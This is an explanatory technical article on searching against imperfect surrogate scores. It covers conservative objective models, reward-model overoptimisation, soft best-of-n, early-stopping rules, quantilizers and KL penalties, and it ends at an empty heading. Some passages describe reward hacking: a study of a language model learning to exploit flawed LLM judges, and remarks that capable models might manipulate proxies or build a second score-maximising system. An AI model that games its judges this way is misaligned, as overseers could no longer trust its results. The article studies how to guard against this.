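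Ma and Zhao prove that a search can use any surrogate, however bad, as long as the search bases its conclusions only on real evaluations. It may use the surrogate to choose what to try next, but not to decide which candidates to reject, when to stop or what value to report. A bad surrogate then wastes evaluations without making the conclusions wrong. If the search instead records predictions as if they were measurements, wrong predictions can count as evidence for themselves. In one case they construct, such a search always selects the worse of two candidates without running any real evaluations.

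This guarantee covers only U. Ma and Zhao cite an autonomous laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks, guided by predicted stability. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known. The laboratory had already made and measured the materials, so repeating the measurements and interpreting them the same way would presumably not have exposed the problem.

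### When optimism is affordable

Zim and Holeňa use an *ensemble* as their surrogate: five neural networks, each trained on a different random resample of the same evaluations. With M networks that predict f₁(x), …, f_M(x), the mean and variance of the predictions are

μ(x) = (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x) and σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ(x) − μ(x))².

The standard deviation σ measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose the five networks predict 7.6, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.4 for candidate A, and 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 for candidate B. Then σ is 0.26 for A and 2.83 for B.

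| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, μ + 2σ | 8.5 | 15.7 | B |
| Lower confidence bound, μ − 2σ | 7.5 | 4.3 | A |
| Lowest of the five predictions | 7.6 | 6.0 | A |

*Bayesian optimisation* uses a model that estimates its own uncertainty to choose a candidate, evaluates that candidate, and updates the model with the result. One common rule picks the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + βσ, where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty, and a larger β gives uncertainty more weight. Here the rule picks B. If B scores 14, the search has found something much better than A. If B scores 1, the search has used one evaluation, but it can still return A, and the model is now more accurate near B. Optimism about uncertain candidates is therefore reasonable when a mistake wastes only one test, but the argument would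 not apply to an aircraft whose test flight could kill the pilot.

Zim and Holeňa's method also relies on regular real evaluations, but it does not use the variance to decide which candidates to test. It evaluates a whole generation of CMA-ES candidates and uses Kendall's τ to compare their order with the order the surrogate predicted. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If τ is at least 0.75, so that at least 87.5% of pairs agree, CMA-ES may run for four generations on the surrogate alone. If τ is below 0.45, the next generation gets real evaluations again. A bad surrogate can therefore mislead the search for only a few generations at a time, and the method returns the best candidate it has really evaluated.

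*Offline optimisation* has no such correction. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) defines the task as optimising a black-box function using only a fixed dataset. If the designers choose B and it scores 1, they learn this only after committing to it. A pessimistic rule is safer, and the usual one chooses the candidate with the highest *lower confidence bound*, μ − βσ. In the example, this rule picks A for any β above about 0.8.

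The search selected B for its high prediction, so that prediction is likely to be too high (the optimiser's curse). Without this bias, a designer who cared only about the average outcome should still choose B. Among 1,000 candidates that all have a true score of 0 and independent normal prediction errors with a standard deviation of 3, the highest prediction averages about 9.7, so a prediction of 10 is weak evidence that B is good. Like shrinkage, a lower confidence bound subtracts more from uncertain predictions than from precise ones, but it uses a rule of thumb instead of a prior.

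### When every member of an ensemble is wrong

The five networks might predict 14.8, 14.9, 15.0, 15.1 and 15.2 for another candidate, C. Its lower confidence bound with β = 2 would be 14.7, so the pessimistic rule would choose C even if its true score were 0. The rule doesn't prevent this mistake because σ measures disagreement between the networks, and they all make nearly the same wrong prediction.

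Models can easily agree in this way when they share training data and assumptions. In the leg-length example, suppose the engineers have tested 100 robots and fit straight lines to many resamples of the results. At a length of 6, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so the lower confidence bound with β = 2 is still nearly 30. This bound keeps rising with leg length unless β is above about 150. All the lines are wrong because the real curve bends outside the tested range.

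Nguyen and colleagues also found faults shared between neural networks. They evolved pictures to fool one network, then showed them to a second. The second network had either the same design with a different random starting point, or a different design trained on the same data. Some pictures got at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others fooled only the network they had evolved on. An ensemble of the two networks would give a large σ to pictures that fooled only one and a small σ to those that fooled both, so a search on its lower confidence bound would favour pictures that fool both.

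Training the surrogates on independent data would probably help more than starting them from different random points, but not if the data come from the same faulty evaluation. For example, five surrogates trained on separate runs of the soft-robot simulator would all learn that vibrating bodies travel far.

### Conservative objective models

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) trains a single surrogate to be pessimistic, without an uncertainty estimate. During training, the method finds the inputs a search would reach and lowers the surrogate's predictions there.

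1. Take designs from the dataset and improve each by *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly changes a design in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. The method takes 50 such steps.
2. Adjust the surrogate to lower its predictions for the designs that gradient ascent has reached.
3. At the same time, hold up its predictions for the designs in the dataset and fit them to the measured scores. Otherwise, predictions might sink everywhere.
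4. Repeat these steps with the adjusted surrogate until training ends.
5. Start from the best design in the dataset, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished surrogate, and return the result.

Gradient ascent is possible because the surrogate is a neural network whose formula is known. The real evaluation can still be a black box.

Let D be the dataset and μ_adv the distribution of designs that gradient ascent reaches. Training minimises

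α·(E_{x∼μ_adv}[Û(x)] − E_{x∼D}[Û(x)]) + ½·E_{(x,y)∼D}[(Û(x) − y)²],

where y is the measured score. The squared term is the usual loss for fitting a model. The term multiplied by α is the average prediction for the designs reached by ascent minus the average prediction for the data. With α = 0, this is an ordinary surrogate. With a very large α, predictions fall so steeply away from the data that the search hardly moves.

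Suppose the surrogate in the leg-length example is a line with slope b, and each step of ascent adds 0.02·b to the leg length, so 50 steps add b. The squared term pulls the slope towards 5, and the other term pulls it towards 0. They balance when αb = (5 − b)/12, where 1/12 is the variance of the tested lengths, which gives b = 5/(1 + 12α). The search starts from length 1, which has the best score in the data, 5.

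| α | Slope of the surrogate | Final length | Predicted score | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 30.2 | 0 |
| 1/12 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 10.2 | 8.75 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 3 | 7.7 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

An intermediate α gives the best result here. Even with that α, the line's highest prediction is at length 6, so the step limit also matters. Trabucco and colleagues use the same number of steps in training and in the final search, which keeps the search in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

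Their main theoretical result states that, if α is large enough, the average prediction for the designs that ascent reaches is no higher than their average real score. The proof assumes the following:

- The real score and the surrogate can change only at limited rates, and the surrogate's limit is sufficiently larger.
- Ascent includes random noise, so that it has some chance of reaching any design.
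- The network behaves as in the *neural tangent kernel* approximation, which describes extremely wide networks trained in small steps. The kernel, which measures how training on one design changes the prediction for another, has to be positive semi-definite.

The guarantee holds on average over starting points, not for each design. In the example, the average prediction equals the average real score at α = 1/12, but the search from the best starting point still ends at a design with a predicted score of 10.2 and a real score of 8.75. The guarantee also doesn't ensure a good design, since a surrogate that predicts an extremely low score everywhere outside the data satisfies it.

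Finding the threshold of 1/12 required knowing the real function. In practice, Trabucco and colleagues set a limit on how far the average prediction at the designs reached by ascent can exceed the average for the data, and adjust α during training to stay within it. With scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. This procedure doesn't check whether α is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

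### Results and later comparisons

Trabucco and colleagues tested the conservative method on seven tasks involving proteins, DNA, superconductors and simulated robots. Its score was the highest, or within one standard deviation of the highest, on four of the seven. Model inversion networks, an older method that generates designs from a desired score, matched this count, but the conservative method had a higher normalised average, 0.985 against 0.745. Plain gradient ascent on a single surrogate averaged 0.750, and ascent on the mean of an ensemble averaged 0.852. Plain ascent could find good designs if someone chose the number of steps by hand, but its designs soon got worse with more steps, much as true value falls when people over-optimise reward models. The quality of the conservative method's designs was more stable.

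The test behind these figures favours risky methods more than a real offline problem might. Each method submitted 128 designs and was judged only on the best real score among them, so it could do well even if the other 127 failed. When Trabucco and colleagues looked at the median design instead, the conservative method averaged 0.590, barely ahead of the 0.574 for model inversion networks. Its median designs for superconductors, robot ants and hopping robots scored below the best design already in the dataset. On those tasks, a designer who could build only one of the 128 would often have done better to keep the best existing design.

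*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 methods on four tasks. Conservative objective models have a mean rank of 13.25, slightly worse than the 12.75 for plain gradient ascent. The scores, which also cover three RNA design tasks, are more mixed.

| Task | Conservative objective models | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Body of a robot ant | 0.882 | 0.293 |
| Body of a four-legged robot, D'Kitty | 0.932 | 0.860 |
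| DNA sequences of length 8 | 0.940 | 0.985 |
| DNA sequences of length 10 | 0.621 | 0.638 |
| RNA task A | 0.187 | 0.518 |
| RNA task B | 0.144 | 0.499 |
| RNA task C | 0.209 | 0.496 |

Pessimism prevented a very bad result for the robot ant, which a mean rank does not show because it ignores the size of the differences. On the RNA tasks pessimism did much worse, perhaps because it kept the search away from good designs. Gradient ascent in step 1 does not separate overrated designs from good ones, so training lowers the predictions for both. Dao and colleagues also left out the hopping-robot task, where Trabucco and colleagues had reported their largest gain, because earlier work had found its evaluations noisy and inaccurate.

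Pessimism seems to matter more when the data are poor. When Dao and colleagues trained the methods on only the worst-scoring 20% of designs for the length-8 DNA task, conservative models still reached 0.872, while plain gradient ascent reached 0.480.

Their own method, ROOT, has the best mean rank, 1.25. It fits many smooth functions to the dataset, finds low- and high-scoring designs on each, and trains a model to turn the low-scoring ones into high-scoring ones. It then applies that model to the best designs in the data. The next best method, with a mean rank of 6.25, trains its surrogate to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports the same idea as a proposed new direction for the field. Ma and Zhao support it theoretically by showing that a surrogate's choices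 from every possible pool are within ε of the best if and only if it never reverses two candidates whose real scores differ by more than ε. However, a model that orders the dataset correctly can still misorder designs unlike any in it, so other methods keep the search close to the dataset.

### Exploits in the data and flaws in learned judges

Conservative training depends on the scores in the dataset being right. If some designs in the data scored well because of a bug, the third step keeps the predictions for those designs from falling, as it does for the rest of the data. The final search starts from the best-scoring design in the data, which may be an exploit.

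Benchmarks for offline optimisation can have the same problem. For three of the seven tasks in Trabucco and colleagues' comparison, the "real" score came from another learned model trained on a larger dataset. On the protein task, for example, that model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with held-out measurements. A method could raise its score by finding proteins that this model scores too highly. The length-8 DNA task avoids the problem because researchers had measured every possible sequence.

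Errors in the score also matter when a language model serves as the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a judge marked its answer correct. The judges had known flaws and sometimes accepted answers that contained no solution. To predict which flaw the model would exploit first during training, they multiplied how often the untrained model produced answers that exploited each flaw by how often the judge accepted those answers. They called the product *exposure*.

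With 256 answers per training step, a flaw that appears in one answer in 1,000 and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.2 undeserved rewards per step. A flaw that appears in one answer in 50 and that the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 1.5, so training reinforces it sooner. Training exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first flaw exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, meaning the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs. Predicting what a search will find therefore requires knowing how often the model produces each flaw before training, as well as how often the judge accepts it.

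Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of these answers to the model's earlier training, because it almost never produced them on its own. In control runs without the added examples, the model exploited none of the flaws within 300 training steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which flaw a model exploits first than of how often it finds one in ordinary training.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one flaw with a fixed rule. Training then exploited a different flaw in each run, and exposure had correctly predicted that flaw in three of the four.

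## Limiting how strongly the search selects

A conservative surrogate changes the score that the search maximises. Designers can also leave the score unchanged and select less strongly, by comparing fewer candidates, stopping sooner or choosing at random among good candidates. Each of these methods lowers the expected score. Whether it raises the true value depends on the point at which further selection starts to reduce that value. Researchers have measured that point for language models.

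### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people.

1. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and labelled the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
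2. Proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from 90% of these labels.
3. The researchers optimised a language model's answers against a proxy. They used either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. The gold model then scored the answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and let R be the gain in gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

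R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, R peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best n is about 1,400, for a gain of 1.25. A million draws would still give a gain of 1.02, and it would take about 200 billion to lose it all.

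Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the optimised language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

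Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors more selection always helps.

The gold model is also the experiment's main limitation. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, so it misses any difference between what people's labels reward and what people want. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so they may share faults that this design cannot detect. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, since more capable models might actively manipulate a proxy.

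The rise and fall also occurs without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for best-of-n on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. It is less clear how the peak depends on the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect.

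### Tuning the strength of selection

If true value has a single peak, a designer can look for it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that draw several answers from a fixed model and select one by its score. They state a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the average true value does one of four things:

- it rises throughout
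- it rises and then falls
- it falls and then rises
- it falls throughout.

The theorem is stated too generally, because it covers best-of-n with any true value that is bounded and never negative. Suppose candidates have a true value of 1 if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true value of best-of-n is then 0.61 at n = 3, about 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if true value has at most one peak or trough when plotted against score percentile.

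Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the selection strength at which the expected true value stops rising. It needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, for instance from a better but more expensive judge. One of the methods it can tune is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λ·Uᵢ), where Uᵢ is the candidate's proxy score. At λ = 0 all n candidates are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, proxy score and true value are uncorrelated among the returned answers. If they are still positively correlated, a higher λ would raise the expected true value.

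In one experiment with 60,000 answers, the proxy agreed with the true score except among the top 5%, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave an expected true score about 10% higher than best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also trained proxies on a gold model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When true value rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, a well-chosen λ reached the peak and avoided the decline. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

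How well soft selection handles a bug depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier example of a rare bug, one candidate in 100,000 scores 20 and is worth nothing, while the others have accurate, normally distributed scores. If a sample of 100,000 contains one bugged candidate, soft selection with λ = 1 returns it 99.97% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces this to 16%, but the selected candidates without the bug then score only 0.5 on average. HedgeTune replaces each score with its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, so the bugged candidate ranks just above the best of the others. Even λ = 100 then returns it only 0.1% of the time, and the selected candidates without the bug average about 2.5 on the original scale.

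*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on robot-control models, with 75 candidates at each choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both measures of performance under every type of error, so the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

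### Stopping early

*Early stopping* ends a search before it reaches the highest score it could find. This means choosing a smaller n in best-of-n, or running fewer generations in an evolution strategy. The designer needs some sign other than the score to decide when to stop, because the score keeps rising.

Engineers can inspect what the search returns. In the rare-bug example, an engineer who ran 30 separate searches of 10,000 candidates and judged each winner by hand would have a 95% chance of seeing the bug, compared with 1% for inspecting 1,000 random candidates.

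Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no inspection during the search. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Its *policy* determines how often it takes each action in each state, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of the point, so each reward function has one direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the directions for the proxy reward and the true reward.

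1. Inside the shape, the search moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90°, the true reward rises too.
2. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and move along the face. Let φ be the angle between its new direction and the proxy's.
3. The true reward's direction may lie on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of up to φ + θ from the search's direction. If that is more than 90°, the true reward may be falling.

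The search should therefore stop when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which happens when cos φ drops below sin θ. The designer can measure cos φ by dividing the current rate at which the proxy reward rises per unit of distance by the rate in step 1. If θ is 30°, the search must stop when cos φ drops below 0.5. If the search first turns to φ = 50°, cos φ is 0.64 and the search may continue. If the next face turns it to 70°, cos φ is 0.34 and it must stop. Each turn takes a search of this kind further from the proxy's direction, so the danger grows as the search goes on.

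Karwowski and colleagues tested many small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every decline, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It lost this much because it guards against a decline in every true reward within the angle θ, although most of these would have kept rising. The rule therefore suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

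The rule also requires an upper limit on θ. Setting the limit too high only stops the search sooner than necessary, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that setting it too low can be as bad as having no rule. They suggest estimating θ from how the proxy was trained or from resource-intensive evaluations of the true reward, but a rare bug can make such an estimate too low. When an agent picks one of many equally likely candidates, the cosine of θ equals the correlation between score and true value. In the rare-bug example, this correlation is 0.998, so θ is about 3.6°. An engineer who estimated θ from 1,000 random candidates would almost certainly see no error and conclude that θ is 0°, and the rule would then never stop the search.

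### Accepting any candidate above a threshold

*Satisficing* means accepting any candidate that is good enough rather than looking for the best. A threshold alone doesn't make this safe, because a high-scoring exploit also passes. The result depends on which acceptable candidate the search finds first.

Suppose an engineer draws random candidates in the rare-bug example and accepts the first that scores at least 2.33. About 1% of candidates pass, and 0.1% of those have the bug, so she has a 0.1% chance of accepting a bugged candidate. With the same threshold, a search that proposes the bugged candidate first would return it every time. This could happen if the candidates come from a language model that has seen similar exploits.

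Raising the threshold makes the random method dangerous too. At 4.5, about three quarters of the candidates that pass have the bug. At 10, candidates without the bug pass so rarely that the search will in practice continue until it finds one with the bug. A designer who doesn't know what scores are achievable without the bug may set a target so high that only an exploit is likely to meet it.

Another objection applies when the candidates are plans for an AI system to carry out. One way to meet a target is to build a second system that maximises the score, and a rule that accepts any plan that meets the target does not exclude this one.

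### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor proposed a way to control both the threshold and the order. *New paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, summarises the proposal. A *quantilizer* samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the base distribution p. If the candidates are ranked from highest to lowest score, the cut falls at the candidate where their total base probability reaches q. The quantilizer returns each candidate x above the cut with probability p(x)/q, returns the candidate at the cut with the remaining probability, and never returns one below it.

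This limits the expected cost of any fault, including one that nobody has thought of. Let c(x) be a cost that is never negative, and write Q(x) for the probability that the quantilizer returns x. Since Q(x) is never more than p(x)/q,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x)/q)·c(x) = E_p[c]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 1% has at most 100 times the expected cost of a random draw from p. If the cost is 1 for an exploit and 0 for anything else, exploits are at most 100 times as common as in random draws from p.

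No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a method returned some candidate x with a probability above p(x)/q, a cost that fell only on that candidate would break the bound. Any method that satisfies the bound for all costs must therefore return each candidate with a probability of at most p(x)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score within that limit by starting with the best candidates and giving each as much probability as the limit allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

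GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but it is easy to implement for a black-box search if the designer can sample from p. She can draw 10,000 candidates, rank them, and return one of the top 100 at random. The bound holds exactly for this procedure, because candidate x appears on average 10,000·p(x) times in the sample and each appearance has at most a 1% chance of selection. Drawing 100 candidates and returning the top one, known as best-of-100, also satisfies the bound for q = 1%.

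The table applies both methods to the rare bug.

| Method | Chance of a bugged pick | Average score of honest picks | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0.1% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Best of 100 | 0.1% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 1% | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1% | 3.24 | 3.21 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01% | 10% | 3.98 | 3.59 |
| Best of 10,000 | 9.5% | 3.85 | 3.49 |
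| Quantilizer, q = 0.001% | 100% | none | 0 |
| Best of 100,000 | 63% | 4.38 | 1.6 |

For the same risk, the quantilizer does slightly better than best-of-n until q gets too small. Best-of-100 makes only the very top-ranked candidates 100 times as likely, while the quantilizer does this for the whole top 1%. Most of the protection, though, comes from the limit on selection that both methods share. At q = 0.001%, bugged candidates fill the top fraction, so the quantilizer returns only bugged candidates.

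### When the guarantee applies

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) asks which method guarantees the highest true value when designers know little about the error E = U − V beyond the fact that its average over the base distribution is at most k. The base distribution represents human demonstrations, since people may leave something out of the score but should still mostly behave acceptably. The best method depends on what else the designers know.

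| Possible errors | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| The score may overrate a candidate by any amount but never underrates one | A quantilizer |
| The score never overrates a candidate by more than a fixed amount, but may underrate one by any amount | Maximising the score, or copying the base distribution |
| No limit in either direction | Copying the base distribution |

In the first case, the cost is the error, so the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. In the rare-bug example, k is 20/100,000, or 0.0002, so at q = 1% the expected true value is at most 0.02 below the expected score.

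Large errors in both directions can cancel out across the base distribution without cancelling out in its top fraction. Suppose half of all actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average error is zero, but the top 1% by score may all come from the harmful half. MIRI mentions a related limitation, that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Such extreme values seem more likely for actions with far-reaching consequences than for a robot body that engineers can first test in a workshop.

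### Choosing q

A small q raises both the expected score and the limit on expected loss. With normally distributed scores, going from q = 100%, which means copying the base distribution, to q = 1% raises the expected score by about 2.67 and the limit on expected loss by 99k. The change is therefore guaranteed to help only if the average error k is below about 0.027. If the bug affected one candidate in 1,000, k would be 0.02, which is low enough for q = 1%, but q = 0.1% would return only bugged candidates.

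*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a formula for the best reward threshold, δ, in a simple case. An agent can visit N states and stay in one of them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, but m of the states report a wrong reward. The agent chooses at random among the states with a reported reward of at least δ.

Suppose at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pass, as they would if rewards were spread evenly. The corrupted ones then make up at most (m/N)/(1 − δ) of those that pass, and the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward is therefore at least

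δ·(1 − (m/N)/(1 − δ)),

which is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N). If one state in 10,000 is corrupted, the best threshold is 0.99 and the guaranteed reward is about 0.98. If one in 100 is corrupted, the best threshold is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81. A designer who expected the first rate and faced the second would have no guarantee at all, because corrupted states could fill the whole set that passes at 0.99.

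The standard quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, although exploits are most likely there. In the rare-bug example, sampling only between the 98th and 99th percentiles excludes the bug completely but lowers the average score from 2.67 to 2.18. According to an answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the standard method assumes only a limit on the average error. The worst errors could then lie anywhere, including between those two percentiles, so cutting off the top would lower the score without improving the guarantee. Cutting it off can be the better choice if designers have reason to think that the score quickly becomes less accurate near the top.

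No choice of q makes selection much safer when the high-scoring candidates all share the same fault. In the earlier robot example, where the score is speed and extra speed reduces durability, a random design is worth 3.37 on average. A quantilizer's pick averages 3.75 with q = 10%, but only 3.59 with q = 1% and 3.32 with q = 0.01%. Almost every very fast robot is fragile, so picking at random among them does not help much.

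### What the base distribution has to provide

The bound only compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it does not show that the base distribution is safe. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. A system asked to reduce cancer rates would then be unlikely to do so by making people die of something else, since hardly anyone would do that. It would also be unlikely to build a second system that maximises the score, for the same reason. This weighting does not protect against harmful actions that people take often.

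In engineering searches, the encoding can make an exploit more common in the base distribution. Suppose a bugged program can be written in 100 equivalent ways and each honest program in only one. If the search draws uniformly from all written programs, the bug is about 100 times as common as it would be in a uniform draw from distinct behaviours. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% that previously had a 1% risk of returning a bugged program may then return only bugged programs. A language model that often proposes exploits causes the same problem.

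Short programs are another difficulty. If the base distribution generates programs as strings of random bits, a particular 20-bit program comes up about once in a million draws. A quantilizer with q equal to one in a million could then return it every time, however harmful it is. The program might be far rarer in a base distribution of programs that people would write, but the designer would need a way to sample from that distribution.

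The limit on the harm a quantilizer can do also limits its benefits. If an excellent design has a base probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a one in ten million chance of returning it. An evolution strategy or AlphaEvolve might reach that design through a series of small improvements. A quantilizer is therefore most useful when a design somewhat better than usual is good enough.

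### Repeated selection

Risks add up when people use a quantilizer many times. If each use has a 0.1% chance of picking a bugged solution, 1,000 independent uses have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The same number of random draws from the base distribution would have a 1% chance.

If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each separate choice, the expected total is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. But some choices do harm only in combination. Suppose a robot has ten joints and a separate quantilizer with q = 10% chooses each one. Under the base distribution, the chance that all ten joints come from their own top 10% is one in ten billion. The separate quantilizers produce this combination every time, so if it tears the robot apart, the robot will always break. A single quantilizer with q = 10% that chose the whole robot would produce the combination with a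 probability of at most one in a billion.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions with a finite number of states. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. However, the extension relies on a generalised form of the assumption that costs in different rounds are independent, which excludes cases like the ten joints.

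The same multiplication limits the use of quantilizers inside an evolutionary search. Each generation of a search that keeps the better half of its candidates, as CMA-ES roughly does, is only as selective as a quantilizer with q = 50%. But after 20 generations, even without mutation, the search can make a candidate about a million times as likely as it was at the start, and with mutation there is no fixed limit.

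### Tests with demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments with a faulty score.

| Task | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A car between two hills | Distance to the right | Points for reaching the finish quickly |
| A hopping robot | How far it leans forward | Distance travelled and time upright |
| Video pinball | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

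People first demonstrated each task. For each quantilizer, a neural network learned to imitate only the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 1%. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the faulty score.

Reinforcement learning got high scores but low true value in all three environments, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with q = 1% was much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but those with larger q were not. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks.

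Pinball is the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applies, since trapping the ball can only lower the true value. However, the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from demonstrations. The network for q = 1% was trained on about four of the 380 recorded pinball games.

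## Keeping the search close to known solutions

Designers can also limit how far a search moves from solutions they already understand. Some methods penalise the difference between the distribution of returned candidates and the base distribution p. Others restrict which candidates are allowed, for example to designs that resemble ones people have tested. Both approaches rely on the score being more accurate for familiar candidates.

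### KL penalties

The most common penalty uses the KL divergence from the base distribution. The search chooses a distribution q to maximise

E_q[U] − β·KL(q‖p),

where a larger β keeps q closer to p. Companies that train chatbots against a reward model use this penalty, and their p is the language model as it was before that training.

The best q gives each candidate a probability proportional to p(x)·exp(U(x)/β). To see why, call this distribution q* and let Z be the sum of p(x)·exp(U(x)/β) over all candidates. The objective then equals

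β·log Z − β·KL(q‖q*).

Z does not depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) is zero only if q equals q*, so the solution is the Boltzmann optimiser with k = 1/β.

In the rare-bug example, where one candidate in 100,000 scores 20 but has a true value of 0, a search with β = 1 returns that candidate 99.97% of the time. With β = 3, this falls to 0.7%, but the other candidates it returns have an average true value of only 0.33. The best practical value of β is about 2.1, which gives an expected true value of 0.42. A quantilizer with q = 1% has an expected true value of 2.66.

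The penalty does badly here because the solution depends on the size of the scores, and a score of 20 is very large. If the designers cap all scores at 5, β = 0.5 gives an expected true value of 1.94. But a cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were capped.

Wahi gives a bound on how much a KL limit can achieve when every candidate's error lies in an interval of width M:

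|E_q[E] − E_p[E]| ≤ M·√(KL(q‖p)/2).

The proof has two steps. First, if q differs from p by moving a share s of the probability to other candidates, the average error changes by at most M·s. Second, s is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, a standard result.

With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the change in expected error to 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is M, so the bound gives no information. The bound can also be very loose. In the rare-bug example, M is 20, so the bound at 0.02 nats is 2, although the largest possible change at that distance is about 0.08. The bound covers only the change in error, so the true value can still fall while the search stays within the bound.

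### Unlimited score at almost no distance

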